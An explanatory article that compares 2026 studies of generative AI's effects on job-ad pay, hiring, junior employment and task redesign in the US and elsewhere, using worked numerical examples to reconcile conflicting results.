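Two US studies published within four weeks of each other in 2026 reached seemingly contradictory results, but they could both be right because they made different comparisons. Jack Kennedy of Indeed Hiring Lab compared average pay across occupations and found that advertised pay had risen fastest in those most exposed to AI. *The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026) compared jobs inside the same firm and found that posted pay in highly exposed jobs had fallen by 8.7% relative to pay in slightly exposed ones.

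### Pay growth in Indeed's ads

Kennedy ranked occupations by the share of their required skills that generative AI could carry out or change. The most exposed third includes software development, data analysis, marketing and banking. The least exposed third includes nursing, food service, cleaning and manufacturing. Four-Leaf's *Is AI pushing pay down?* (2026), a summary by a company that sells interview coaching, reports that advertised pay rose by about 46% in the most exposed third and 25% in the least exposed from 2021 to 2026. Tech Times' *AI Is Cutting Jobs While AI-Exposed Pay Rises* (2026) puts the rise at 41% for moderately exposed occupations and 39% for all ads.

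Kennedy's groups reflect exposure to AI, not demand for AI skills. The Kobeissi Letter, a financial newsletter, nonetheless took these figures as a sign that firms are competing for people with AI skills.

Advertised pay in the most exposed third of jobs grew by about 17% relative to the least exposed third (1.46 / 1.25 = 1.17). Much of that gap could have opened without AI, so Kennedy used difference-in-differences, with three controls, to estimate how much faster pay in exposed jobs grew after ChatGPT's release.

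| What the model holds constant | Extra pay growth in exposed jobs after ChatGPT | On an $80,000 salary |
|---|---|---|
| Mix of occupations | 5.7% | $4,560 |
| Job title | 4.7% | $3,760 |
| Mix of seniority within each occupation | 2.4% (not significant) | $1,920 |

The three estimates are alternatives, so the third doesn't also include the controls from the first two. The third is too imprecise to support a firm conclusion. If its 95% confidence interval is symmetrical and includes zero, the interval must also reach at least 4.8%, so the result is also consistent with the 4.7% from the model above it.

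Some of the difference may also come from whether jobs are salaried or hourly. In a separate analysis, Indeed Hiring Lab found that posted pay rose by 2.9% for salaried jobs and 1.7% for hourly ones between the first quarters of 2025 and 2026. Software and banking jobs are more often salaried than cleaning and food service jobs, so their average posted pay would have grown faster that year even without any effect from AI.

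### How a shift towards senior jobs raises average pay

According to Four-Leaf, entry-level jobs in the most exposed occupations fell from 29% of the ads that stated pay in 2021 to 10% in 2026, while senior jobs rose from 22% to 47%. This shift would raise average advertised pay even if no employer changed a salary. For example, if entry-level jobs paid $50,000, mid-level jobs $80,000 and senior jobs $120,000 in both years, and all the remaining ads were for mid-level jobs, the average would rise from about $80,000 to $96,000.

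| Level | Pay | Share of ads, 2021 | Share of ads, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | $50,000 | 29% | 10% |
| Middle | $80,000 | 49% | 43% |
| Senior | $120,000 | 22% | 47% |
| **Average pay** | | **$80,100** | **$95,800** |

The average rises by 20%, and nobody in any of these jobs earns a dollar more.

Ads in the least exposed occupations also shifted towards senior jobs, by about a third as much. If those occupations had the same starting mix and the same three salaries, the shift would raise their average pay by about 6.5%. Removing the effect of the shift from both groups leaves pay growth of about 22% in the most exposed occupations (1.46 / 1.196) and 17% in the least exposed (1.25 / 1.065). The gap shrinks from 21 percentage points to 5.

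The true salaries are different. Senior cleaners probably earn less than 2.4 times as much as new ones. If so, the tilt raised pay in the least exposed group by less, and the remaining gap would be even smaller.

### Whether controlling for seniority over-corrects

Kennedy warns that controlling for seniority "may tend to over-correct". For example, if banks advertise fewer junior jobs because AI now writes the first drafts that junior analysts used to write, the shift towards senior jobs is an effect of AI. A model that holds the seniority mix constant would remove that effect.

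This is a good objection if the aim is to measure how AI changed the average salary in an occupation's ads, but it matters less for finding out whether AI made analysts more valuable. In the example, average pay rises by 20% because employers stopped advertising the lowest-paid jobs, which leaves graduates with fewer openings and doesn't raise senior analysts' pay. Counting this as a pay premium would be misleading, even if AI caused the whole rise.

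AI probably caused some of the shift. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) followed 65 million workers at more than 280,000 US firms and found that junior employment fell sharply at firms that had started to adopt generative AI, relative to firms that hadn't. But the least exposed occupations shifted too. If the same causes shifted the exposed occupations by the same amount, AI could account for at most about two-thirds of their change.

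The control could also remove too little. If an employer renames a mid-level job "senior analyst" and keeps the pay the same, the model classifies it as a senior job.

Kennedy also compared pay growth at each level of seniority. Measured from 2021, pay in exposed jobs grew much more than in other jobs at senior level, but only about 2 points more at entry level. Measured from 2022, the entry-level gain was about 5 points, and the gains were much more even across levels. Exposed entry-level pay must have lost about 3 points relative to other entry-level pay between 2021 and 2022. Most of the underlying estimates weren't statistically significant, so the pattern by seniority is only suggestive.

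### Falling relative pay inside the same firms

Azar and colleagues studied US firms in knowledge-intensive industries (information, finance, real estate, professional services, company management and administrative services). Their main data came from Revelio Labs, which combines job ads with online CVs and professional profiles. They followed about 1.7 million combinations of firm, occupation and metropolitan area from 2018 to June 2026. They used Eloundou and colleagues' measure to score each combination's exposure, based on the jobs that existed on the day ChatGPT was released.

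The regression has a fixed effect for each firm in each year. It might compare how pay changed for a bank's credit analysts with how it changed for the same bank's security guards. If the bank had a bad year and cut every new salary by 5%, the fixed effect would remove that cut. Other fixed effects do the same for each metropolitan area in each year, and another control lets pay change differently in occupations suited to home working.

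The coefficient on exposure for starting pay in 2026 was −0.266, which is the change in log pay for a fully exposed job relative to one with no exposure. Few comparisons are that extreme, so Azar and colleagues compare the 90th percentile of exposure with the 10th. The gap between them is about 0.43 in the Revelio data, which gives −0.266 × 0.43 = −0.114, or a fall of 10.8%.

| Pay measure | Average since ChatGPT | Latest year |
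|---|---|---|
| Median pay of all employees (official survey) | −4.6% | −4.9% (2025) |
| Posted pay | about −4.4% | −8.7% (2026) |
| Starting pay | −5.8% | −10.8% (2026) |

The −4.4% is converted from the published coefficient of −0.105, assuming the same 0.43 spread of exposure. It is also more comparable with Kennedy's estimates, which appear to cover the whole period since ChatGPT. The two studies then show roughly a 4% fall and a 2% to 6% rise, rather than a 9% fall and a 21-point rise.

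The starting-pay figure is weaker evidence than it looks because it comes from Revelio's salary model, and a change in the model's inputs could look like a change in pay. Posted wages, which come directly from ads, also fell.

The result held up in several checks. Controlling for new workers' sex, race, education and experience moved the coefficient only from −0.140 to −0.132. But the size of the fall depends a lot on how the data are weighted. When Azar and colleagues gave every combination of firm, occupation and place equal weight, the estimated fall in starting pay shrank from 5.8% to about 2.5%. In the official survey, the 4.6% fall shrank to about 1.3% without the weights they had used to make more and less exposed occupations comparable.

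The fall was largest in junior positions, at 7.5% in 2026, compared with 3.2% in mid-level positions and a statistically insignificant 1.8% in senior ones. Junior workers over 40 lost at least as much as those in their twenties, so the fall isn't limited to new graduates. In Kennedy's figures since 2021, exposed jobs also did best relative to other jobs at senior level and worst at entry level.

All three falls are smaller than the overall 10.8%. This may be because the estimates weight the data differently, or because new positions in exposed jobs shifted towards junior levels within these firms, which would lower average pay. Such a shift would be the opposite of what Kennedy found in Indeed's ads, and surprising given what Hosseini and Lichtinger found about junior employment.

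### Why the two results differ

The two samples cover different jobs. Kennedy's least exposed group includes nurses, cooks and factory workers, most of whom work in industries that Azar and colleagues left out. If pay for nurses and cooks grew slowly for reasons unrelated to AI, pay in exposed jobs would look strong by comparison in Indeed's data but not in the knowledge industries. An analyst's pay can rise relative to that of a cook in another industry while falling relative to that of a receptionist in the same one.

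They also measure exposure differently. Azar and colleagues used Eloundou's scores, while Kennedy probably used Indeed's own index, described in Indeed Hiring Lab's *AI at Work Report 2025* (2025). That index rates how far AI could transform each of almost 2,900 skills, but does not judge whether AI would replace anyone. Kennedy's most exposed group is mostly well-paid professional work, while Eloundou's most exposed occupations include many ordinary office jobs and have pay close to the national median. If pay held up for software developers but not for clerks, the two measures could give different results.

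This can't be the whole explanation, because Azar and colleagues found the largest fall in the information industry, which includes software publishers. The coefficient was −0.195 there, −0.127 in finance and −0.092 in professional services.

The most important difference is probably the unit of comparison. In an invented example, two employers each advertise for analysts, who are highly exposed to AI, and for cleaners, who aren't. From 2021 to 2026, both raise analysts' pay by 10% and cleaners' pay by 15%.

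| | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst pay at employer A | $100,000 | $110,000 |
| Analyst pay at employer B | $60,000 | $66,000 |
| Share of analyst ads from employer A | 50% | 75% |
| **Average analyst pay in ads** | **$80,000** | **$99,000** |
| Cleaner pay at employer A | $40,000 | $46,000 |
| Cleaner pay at employer B | $30,000 | $34,500 |
| Share of cleaner ads from employer A | 50% | 50% |
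| **Average cleaner pay in ads** | **$35,000** | **$40,250** |

At both employers, analysts' pay has fallen by about 4% relative to cleaners' pay (1.10 / 1.15 = 0.957). Average advertised pay has still risen more for analysts (24%) than for cleaners (15%), because the better-paying employer now places a larger share of the analyst ads. Holding job titles constant, as Kennedy did in one model, wouldn't remove this effect, because both employers use the same title.

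Firm-by-year fixed effects would remove it, but they would also remove any raise a company gave all its staff because AI had raised its profits. Azar and colleagues therefore measure how exposed workers' pay changed relative to that of others at the same firm, and their result is compatible with exposed workers earning more than before.

Pay disclosure could also widen the gap between the figures. Kennedy used only ads that state pay, and several disclosure laws took effect around the time ChatGPT was released. If those laws led high-paying technology and finance firms to start stating salaries, average pay in exposed occupations would have risen in the data. The posted wages that Azar and colleagues used have the same gaps, but an employer that starts to state pay has less effect on a comparison within firms. They used starting pay to check the effect of gaps in coverage, and found a larger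 fall when they kept only jobs with a figure for every year.

Indiana's job ads show the same pattern as Indeed's. *Is AI affecting Indiana's labor market?*, published in Indiana University's *InContext*, reports that advertised pay after inflation has risen by 16% in exposed occupations since 2022 and by 11% in unexposed ones. That is a relative gain of about 4.5%, close to Kennedy's first two estimates. It could come from the same changes in which jobs and employers are in the data.

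### Whether employers have gained bargaining power

Pay can fall without job losses if workers get fewer offers from other employers. Azar and colleagues found that moves from one employer to another fell by 2.8 percentage points a year in highly exposed jobs relative to slightly exposed ones, a drop of more than a quarter from the earlier rate. Moves into long spells without work hardly changed. An analyst who doubts she can find another job is less likely to leave over a poor raise, and her employer can also offer less to the next analyst it hires.

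Researchers estimated how strongly workers' decisions to leave depended on posted pay. In the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI, 1% higher pay was associated with about 5.2% fewer departures before ChatGPT's release and 2.9% fewer afterwards.

A standard formula turns such figures into a **markdown**, the gap between what a worker adds to the firm's revenue and what the firm pays, as a share of pay:

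markdown = 1 / (2 × percentage fall in departures for 1% higher pay)

In the most exposed fifth, the markdown rises from 9.7% to 17.0%. A worker who adds $100,000 of value would earn about $91,200 before the rise and $85,500 after it, a cut of 6.2%.

But in the least exposed fifth, the markdown rises from 26.7% to 36.9%, and pay for the same $100,000 worker falls 7.4%, from about $78,900 to $73,100. The markdown grew by a larger proportion in the most exposed jobs only because it started smaller. If the formula is right, employers' growing power would have lowered pay slightly more in the least exposed jobs, so it can't explain why pay in exposed jobs fell relative to pay in other jobs.

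Azar and colleagues offer the markdowns only as an illustration, and they say that weaker demand for exposed tasks could also lead to fewer moves and less sensitivity to pay. Weaker demand looks like the better explanation because it would also reduce what exposed workers add to revenue.

### Whether the change began before ChatGPT

Comparing pay before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 can make an old trend look like an effect of AI. Suppose exposed jobs paid 30% more than others in 2017 and the gap then narrowed by one point every year until 2026. The average gap would be 27.5% for 2017 to 2022 and 22.5% for 2023 to 2026. The 5-point fall would look like an effect of ChatGPT, although the gap narrowed at the same rate before and after its release.

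In Britain, pay in AI-exposed jobs may have fallen relative to other pay after 2022, as Henseke and colleagues estimate, but the pay gap between more and less exposed work had been narrowing since 2017.

The US pay evidence does better on this test. Azar and colleagues estimated the relation between exposure and starting pay separately for each year and found that it barely changed between 2018 and 2022. This also makes it less likely that the fall they found in exposed pay was a return from a peak in the hiring boom after the pandemic. If 2022 had been a peak, exposed pay would have been noticeably lower, relative to other pay, in the years before it.

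Liberty Street Economics' *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026) finds that vacancies in exposed jobs began to fall relative to other vacancies before ChatGPT's release, with no clear break afterwards. InContext's data show the same pattern in Indiana. Higher interest rates and the end of the technology hiring boom are obvious alternatives to AI as causes. Both could also have lowered pay a year or so later, because employers usually cut vacancies before they cut salaries.

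Firm-by-year fixed effects only partly deal with this. A technology company in a slump may stop competing for developers while still needing as many security guards, and the fixed effects remove only changes that affect both jobs. Azar and colleagues therefore added fixed effects for each occupation in each year, which remove any national slump in demand for developers. The coefficient became more negative, moving from −0.140 to −0.220. This estimate depends on small differences between employers in the detailed jobs that make up the same occupation, so it is more useful for testing whether exposure matters than for measuring how much pay fell.

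The pay gap Kennedy found opened later. Advertised pay in the most and least exposed groups grew at a similar rate for about a year after ChatGPT's release, then diverged around 2024. This delay is consistent with both gradual adoption of AI and the gradual shift towards senior ads, so it isn't evidence for one over the other.

### What employers actually pay

Pay has moved much less in payroll records than in job ads. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, studied monthly records to September 2025 from ADP, the largest US payroll software provider. They found that employers had adjusted to AI mainly by employing fewer young workers in exposed occupations, and that pay had changed little. *You're (not) Hired*, a study of official US data on early-career workers, found that their earnings had grown slightly more slowly in the most exposed industries than in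 others.

In *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026) followed Danish firms that first used AI in 2023, linking an official survey of the technology firms use to a register of every monthly wage payment. Those firms hired less than their earlier growth would have predicted, but wages didn't respond.

Posted pay should move before average pay, because most people on a payroll started years earlier and employers rarely cut the salaries of existing staff. If a fifth of the staff were new, a 9% fall in pay for new hires would lower the average by under 2%. This could reconcile the payroll studies with the fall in posted pay that Azar and colleagues found, but it makes their result from the official survey harder to explain, because that survey covers all employees and they still estimated a 4.9% fall by 2025. Their estimate without the balancing weights, a 1.3% fall, is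 easier to reconcile with the payroll records.

### Advertised pay and AI agents

Most of this evidence concerns the effect of chatbots. In *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by running code, searching databases and using other software. They used records from OpenRouter, a service that connects users to hundreds of AI models. Agents' share of the text that models processed there rose from 8.5% in September 2025 to 76.8% a year later.

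Borri and colleagues measured companies' exposure to AI agents from share prices. For each listed US company, they estimated how its share price moved, after allowing for the overall market, in weeks when the use of agents grew quickly. Companies whose shares tended to rise in those weeks got high scores. Companies with higher scores later mentioned AI agents more often in their filings and earnings calls, which suggests that investors were reacting to real exposure.

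They then compared the scores with 34.8 million ads from 1,784 companies, dated from January 2022 to July 2026. Companies with higher scores advertised fewer jobs in the following months, mainly below senior level, but their advertised pay didn't fall.

As in Indeed's data, a shift towards senior jobs could hide a fall in pay, though here only a very small one. After a major release of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, in September 2025, non-senior ads grew by about 4.5% less at companies one standard deviation more exposed, while senior ads showed no significant change. Senior jobs make up about 11% of the ads. If they pay 50% more than the rest, the shift would raise average pay by only about 0.2%.

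The result still doesn't contradict the fall in advertised pay within firms that Azar and colleagues found. Borri and colleagues averaged all the salaries a company advertises, so a rise in pay for other staff could hide a fall for its analysts. Share prices also measure how investors expect AI agents to affect the company, which may have little to do with its workers' tasks.

### Apollo's estimate of a 6.7% fall

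*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo Global Management, reported a 6.7% decline in real wage growth in highly exposed occupations after 2023. It compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 and counted an occupation as highly exposed if it scored at least 0.5 on a measure of how people use Anthropic's Claude. The decline was 24.3% for service workers and 10.7% for the lowest-paid quarter of occupations, with no significant effect on top earners.

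The paper's total implies lower pay, although its wording suggests slower growth. The paper estimates the loss at $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers. That is about $4,800 each, or 6.7% of a salary of about $72,000.

One main weakness of the estimate is that people's use of Claude may itself depend on pay and on who works in an occupation. When Azar and colleagues used a similar measure, their coefficient for starting pay shrank from −0.140 to −0.041. They treat even the smaller figure as descriptive because of this problem.

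Second, Edlich and Slok control only for occupation and year. Pay for restaurant and warehouse workers rose unusually fast during the labour shortage after the pandemic. Pay in low-paid office jobs would have fallen behind theirs whether or not AI could do any of the work, which may be why the largest estimated losses are among the lowest earners.

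## Whether job ads show work moving between tasks

A bank that starts using AI for its credit reports could move work between tasks in three ways. It could advertise fewer jobs for analysts and more for client managers, which is reallocation. It could advertise as many analyst jobs as before but drop report-writing from the duties, which is job redesign. Or it could ask its current analysts to write fewer reports and see more clients. Job ads can show the first two changes but not the third, because the bank doesn't need an ad to change its staff's duties. Ads also can't show where people who would once have become analysts end up working.

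### Separating the mix of jobs from the work in them

Economists separate reallocation from redesign with a **Kitagawa decomposition**, which Evelyn Kitagawa published in 1955 to explain the difference between two rates. Suppose half of the bank's ads are for analysts, whose work has an AI exposure of 0.8, and half are for client managers, whose exposure is 0.2. The average exposure is 0.50. Two years later, analysts make up 40% of the ads, and their ads list less report-writing, which lowers their exposure to 0.7. The average is now 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.40.

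| Part of the fall | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mix: the shares of ads change, exposure stays as it was | (0.4 − 0.5) × 0.8 + (0.6 − 0.5) × 0.2 | −0.06 |
| Redesign: exposure changes, the shares stay as they were | 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.8) | −0.05 |
| Interaction: both change together | (0.4 − 0.5) × (0.7 − 0.8) | +0.01 |
| **Total** | | **−0.10** |

The interaction is positive because the redesign part uses analysts' original share of the ads, 50%. Their share has fallen to 40%, so the change in their work lowers the average by 0.04 instead of 0.05.

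### US ads: a small fall, about half of it from the mix

Wang and colleagues applied this method to their 9.4 million US ads, running to mid-2025. They sorted the ads into about 25,000 job types, defined by occupation, industry and seniority, and compared each quarter with 2021. From the third quarter of 2023, when average exposure fell clearly below its 2021 level, changes in the mix of job types accounted for 52% of the change in exposure, redesign for 39.5% and the interaction between the two for 8.5%.

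These percentages are based on the size of each part, regardless of whether it is positive or negative. In the bank example, the same method gives 50%, 42% and 8% (0.06, 0.05 and 0.01 out of 0.12), although the mix accounts for 60% of the net fall.

Average exposure fell only slightly, never more than about 0.02 below its 2021 level of roughly 0.40. If each ad listed ten equally important tasks, a 0.02 fall would be equivalent to one ad in five replacing one task that AI can do directly with one that it can't.

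The fall was also uneven. Exposure was 0.002 below its 2021 level in the second quarter of 2023 and 0.018 below it in the third. About two-thirds of the fall had reversed by late 2024, but by mid-2025 exposure was 0.020 below the 2021 level. The part due to job redesign grew over this period, so the swings came mostly from changes in the mix of jobs. This looks more like hiring rising and falling with business conditions than a steady move away from work AI can do.

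The redesign share could be too high. About 87% of the ads have Lightcast's default label, "intermediate". If banks advertise for fewer beginners and more analysts with experience, without using words like "junior" or "senior", the method counts the change as redesign even if no job has changed. The share could also be too low, since an employer may change a job and reuse the old ad.

The parts differ by seniority.

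| Ads | Mix | Redesign | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior | 60% | 18% | 22% |
| Intermediate | 48% | 45% | 7% |
| Senior | 71% | 24% | 5% |

The large interaction for junior jobs comes mainly from employers advertising more of the jobs whose exposure was falling and fewer of those whose exposure was rising. Among senior ads, the mix began moving away from exposed work in the second quarter of 2022, before ChatGPT was released, so something else must have started that shift.

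A decline in remote work may have contributed to the fall in the average AI exposure of job ads. Remote jobs fell from 6.1% of ads before ChatGPT's release to 5.1% afterwards. Before the release, their average exposure was 0.645, compared with 0.386 for other jobs, so a return to the office would lower the average across all ads even if no employer used AI.

### Chinese ads: a change in occupations

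Chen and colleagues found almost no redesign of jobs away from AI-exposed work in China. Between the last quarter of 2023 and April 2026, average exposure in the ads fell by 0.012. The changing mix of occupations lowered exposure by 0.024, but changes within occupations raised it by 0.012, measured by holding each occupation's weight at its starting level.

Hands-on work also grew because employers advertised more manual jobs, not because office jobs became more manual. A score for embodied manual skill rose by 0.050, but by only 0.004 with the occupation weights held fixed.

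Exposed occupations also lost share faster than exposed tasks. An occupation that scored 0.1 higher for exposure lost about 12% of its share of ads relative to others, while a category of tasks that scored 0.1 higher lost about 8% of its share of task mentions. Tasks can outlast an occupation because other occupations include them too. If employers advertise for fewer bookkeepers, for example, some invoice checking may still appear in ads for office managers. Exposure accounts for only about 5% or 6% of the variation in either case.

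Both studies find that the mix of jobs matters most, but they differ on whether the work within jobs is moving away from AI. Differences in scoring may explain part of the disagreement. Chen and colleagues give each task a fixed score, so an occupation's exposure changes only if its ads mention different tasks. Wang and colleagues label each ad separately, so their measure can also change when employers describe the same task differently. The studies also cover different countries and start at different dates.

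Neither study identifies the cause. The fall in exposure in the Chinese ads remained when Chen and colleagues left out property, construction and information technology, which had slumps of their own. But sales work was among the areas that shrank most, and weak demand alone might explain that.

Redesign can also add work to a job. *How Generative AI Adoption Alters the Demand for Cognitive and Social Skills* (Gulati, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) uses 7 million ads from 595 listed US companies to compare the same roles at the same firms before and after ChatGPT's release. In roles whose ads began to list generative AI skills, the share of social skills among all skills listed fell by 3.4% relative to other roles, while the share of cognitive skills held steady.

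The ads had added finance, legal and human resources skills, mostly for non-managers outside those departments, and had not dropped any social skills. Adding one finance skill to a list of thirty that includes one social skill would cut the share of social skills by 3.2%, from 1/30 to 1/31. Gulati and colleagues think AI lets these employees handle administrative work they used to pass to specialists. The ads don't show whether this is right, because an employer might list the same skills if it wanted staff to work more closely with the finance department.

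### Vacancies in exposed occupations

Two regional Federal Reserve Banks studied Lightcast job ads using Anthropic's measures of exposure to AI, and interpreted the results differently. The New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics, dates the start of the decline to before ChatGPT's release. It reports that the gap between more and less exposed occupations stopped widening after 2023, and that ads for junior and senior jobs in exposed occupations moved broadly in parallel. It concludes that AI is not the main cause of the hiring slowdown.

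Dodini and Smith of the Dallas Fed compared occupations within the same industry in Texas (*Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact*, 2026). An occupation with a share of automatable tasks ten percentage points higher had 5% fewer ads, relative to other occupations, by the end of 2023 and about 8% fewer by early 2025. Firms that existed throughout the period cut their ads by similar amounts, so the decline did not come mainly from new companies that need fewer staff. They estimate that AI reduced the total number of online ads in Texas by 2.6% in 2025.

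Their comparison accounts for a slump across a whole industry, such as technology, but not for a change that affects the same occupations in every industry, such as employers deciding they had hired too many office staff. The New York result makes such a change a serious possibility for the US as a whole.

The San Francisco Fed's *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior* found no significant effect of AI so far on the total number of ads in firms and industries. Any large losses in particular occupations must therefore have been offset by ads for other jobs. The Texas results are compatible with this finding, because a firm that advertises for fewer analysts and more technicians may post as many ads as before.

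Schlicht's *Canaries in the column?*, a 2026 post on the Bank of England's staff blog, reports changes in British online job ads from 2023 to early 2026. The third of occupations most exposed to AI lost 15% of their ads, the middle third 10% and the least exposed third 6%. Ads for customer service jobs fell 23% and ads for administrative jobs 22%. If the three groups had started with equal numbers of ads, the most exposed group's share would have fallen from 33.3% to 31.6%.

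The pattern almost disappears when Schlicht compares industries instead of occupations, because one industry can include very different occupations, such as accountants and building staff in professional services. Ads for the jobs least exposed to AI fell too, so AI can't be the whole explanation, and Schlicht thinks it is too early to say how much AI contributed.

### Young workers on company payrolls

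Payroll records are a better guide than ads to who got jobs. In their August 2026 update, Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed between 3.5 and 5 million US employees each month until June 2026. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment had fallen by about 11% since November 2022 in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI, and had grown by about 10% in the other three fifths. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). There was no comparable gap for experienced workers.

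The gap between more and less exposed jobs came from employers hiring fewer young workers into the exposed ones. Young workers' departures from exposed jobs fell at least as much as their departures from less exposed jobs.

This can be consistent with the New York Fed's finding that ads for junior and senior jobs moved in parallel, because a young workforce depends much more on recent hiring. In an invented example, a firm has 100 young and 100 experienced analysts. Each year 40 of the young analysts and 10 of the experienced ones leave or grow too old for their group, and the firm replaces them all. It then permanently cuts hiring by 20% in both groups, to 32 young and 8 experienced analysts a year.

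| | Young analysts | Experienced analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 100 | 100 |
| After one year | 92 | 98 |
| After two years | 87 | 96 |
| After three years | 84 | 95 |

A single equal cut in hiring widens the employment gap for years, so that gap can keep growing even though the gap in ads stopped growing in 2023. The same would happen if high interest rates had caused the cut. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that this doesn't fully explain their results, because employers cut hiring in exposed jobs below the level needed to keep the number of young workers stable. They also found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, which people enter at younger ages.

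From 2022 to 2024, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth in the payroll records. In the American Community Survey, a large official survey, the gap was only 2 points and could easily have been zero. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services (23 and 21 points), so the evidence is strongest for office jobs in those industries. The payroll sample also includes only firms that stayed with the payroll company for the whole period, and new firms may have hired some of the young workers those firms did not.

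The effect on the economy as a whole is small. In early 2026, Atkinson and Yamco of the Dallas Fed calculated that if every job lost among young, highly exposed workers had led to unemployment, the US unemployment rate would have been 0.1 percentage points higher.

Payroll records show how many people work in each occupation, but not which tasks those people do. In a Danish study cited by Wang and colleagues, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked a survey of chatbot use to official records. Workplaces that adopted chatbots reorganised tasks and created new AI-related roles, yet the effect on workers' earnings and hours was close to zero.

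### Why pay can stay still while hiring falls

Base pay in the payroll records has changed little. Even young new hires' starting pay, after inflation, had no obvious relationship with exposure.

Suppose each extra junior analyst a firm hires is worth $300 a year less to it than the one before, and the hundredth is worth $60,000. At a salary of $60,000, the firm employs 100. AI then takes over part of the job, and every analyst is worth $6,000 a year less to the firm.

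| | Salary | Analysts employed |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $60,000 | 100 |
| After AI, salary unchanged | $60,000 | 80 |
| After AI, salary falls halfway | $57,000 | 90 |
| After AI, salary falls by the full $6,000 | $54,000 | 100 |

AI has reduced the value of the work by the same amount in the last three rows. A researcher would miss the effect in the second row by looking only at salaries, even though a fifth of the jobs had gone, and in the last row by looking only at the number of jobs. A stable wage gradient is therefore weak evidence that AI has not affected a job, and the number of ads can be a better signal than the pay in them. Azar and colleagues found that posted pay fell within firms, which would put employers somewhere near the third row.

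Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest two reasons why pay has barely moved. The first is that employers may be slow to lower it, as Hazell and Taska found for advertised wages. This would explain a few months of steady pay better than several years of it, because employers can cut real pay during inflation by giving smaller raises. The second is that AI may be taking over easy tasks in some jobs and expert tasks in others, with opposite effects on pay that roughly cancel out.

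The records may also miss some changes in pay because base pay leaves out bonuses, commission and shares. These matter most in the well-paid office jobs that are most exposed to AI.

### Interest rates, over-hiring and remote work

The US Federal Reserve raised interest rates by more than five percentage points between March 2022 and the summer of 2023. Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) argue in *Looking for the Ladder* that this explains much of the decline in jobs exposed to AI. Those jobs are concentrated in industries they consider sensitive to interest rates, such as information and finance, and ads for them began to fall at about the time rates began to rise. New workers usually suffer most in a slowdown because firms stop hiring and fewer people quit, according to Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026), which reports on their work.

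Evidence from Sweden supports this account. Sweden's central bank began raising interest rates in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's release, so a fall in job ads that began that spring would suggest that interest rates were the cause. A study of all the ads on the public employment service's site, described in ProMarket, found little evidence that ChatGPT had an effect.

By contrast, US payroll records suggest that interest rates are not the main explanation. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates, the estimated relative fall for young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations barely changed, from 17.9 to 17.8 points. The gap also kept widening after rates had stabilised and begun to fall. However, their measure of sensitivity uses data from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, such as construction,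 so it may miss the effect of higher rates on software firms that relied on cheap funding.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), where Brynjolfsson's team works, acknowledges that with the fullest controls the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024. Other causes probably explain at least part of the earlier fall.

Firms also hired heavily during the pandemic, and some of the later decline was a correction. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that young workers' employment in the occupations most exposed to AI rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020, then fell by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall had reversed the earlier rise by November 2022, when ChatGPT was released. The other 17 came afterwards, so over-hiring is a poor explanation for them.

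Remote work is harder to rule out as an explanation for the fall in junior hiring. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, studied 243 million new hires and 407 million ads in the US, the UK, Canada and Australia. When they tested AI exposure and remote work separately, a large increase in either (two standard deviations) predicted a fall of about five percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When they tested both together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. Firms whose staff work from home may find it harder to train beginners, and so hire fewer of them.

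In the payroll records, by contrast, controlling for remote work reduced the relative fall only from 18 points to 15. Among jobs that people can't easily do from home, such as bank tellers and receptionists, the more exposed ones also did worse. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated Lambert and Schindler's analysis as closely as they could and still found that AI exposure predicted fewer junior hires. The results may differ because Lambert and Schindler identified junior hires from job titles in online profiles, while the payroll study used age. A 35-year-old who changes career counts as junior in the first study but not in the second.

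The two causes may also work together. David Deming, an economist who writes the newsletter Forked Lightning, notes in *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that junior hiring began its relative decline in early 2022, before ChatGPT. He argues that remote work had already split junior jobs into separate pieces of digital work, which made them easier to hand to AI. If so, a regression that controls for remote work also removes part of AI's effect.

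Controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation weakens the payroll result more than any of these, halving the relative fall from 18 points to 9. This could mean that graduates' prospects worsened for reasons other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. It could also mean that AI is good at the kind of knowledge universities teach, in which case the control removes some of the effect researchers want to measure.

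The result hardest to explain without AI comes from records of how people use Anthropic's Claude. Young workers' employment fell most in occupations where people mainly delegate whole tasks to Claude, and was flat or rising where they mainly use it as a helper. Each additional standard deviation of delegation went with about 10% lower employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25, and almost no difference for those over 40. Interest rates and remote work don't obviously explain this pattern. But people may delegate the most standardised work, which employers could also have been sending abroad or automating with older software.
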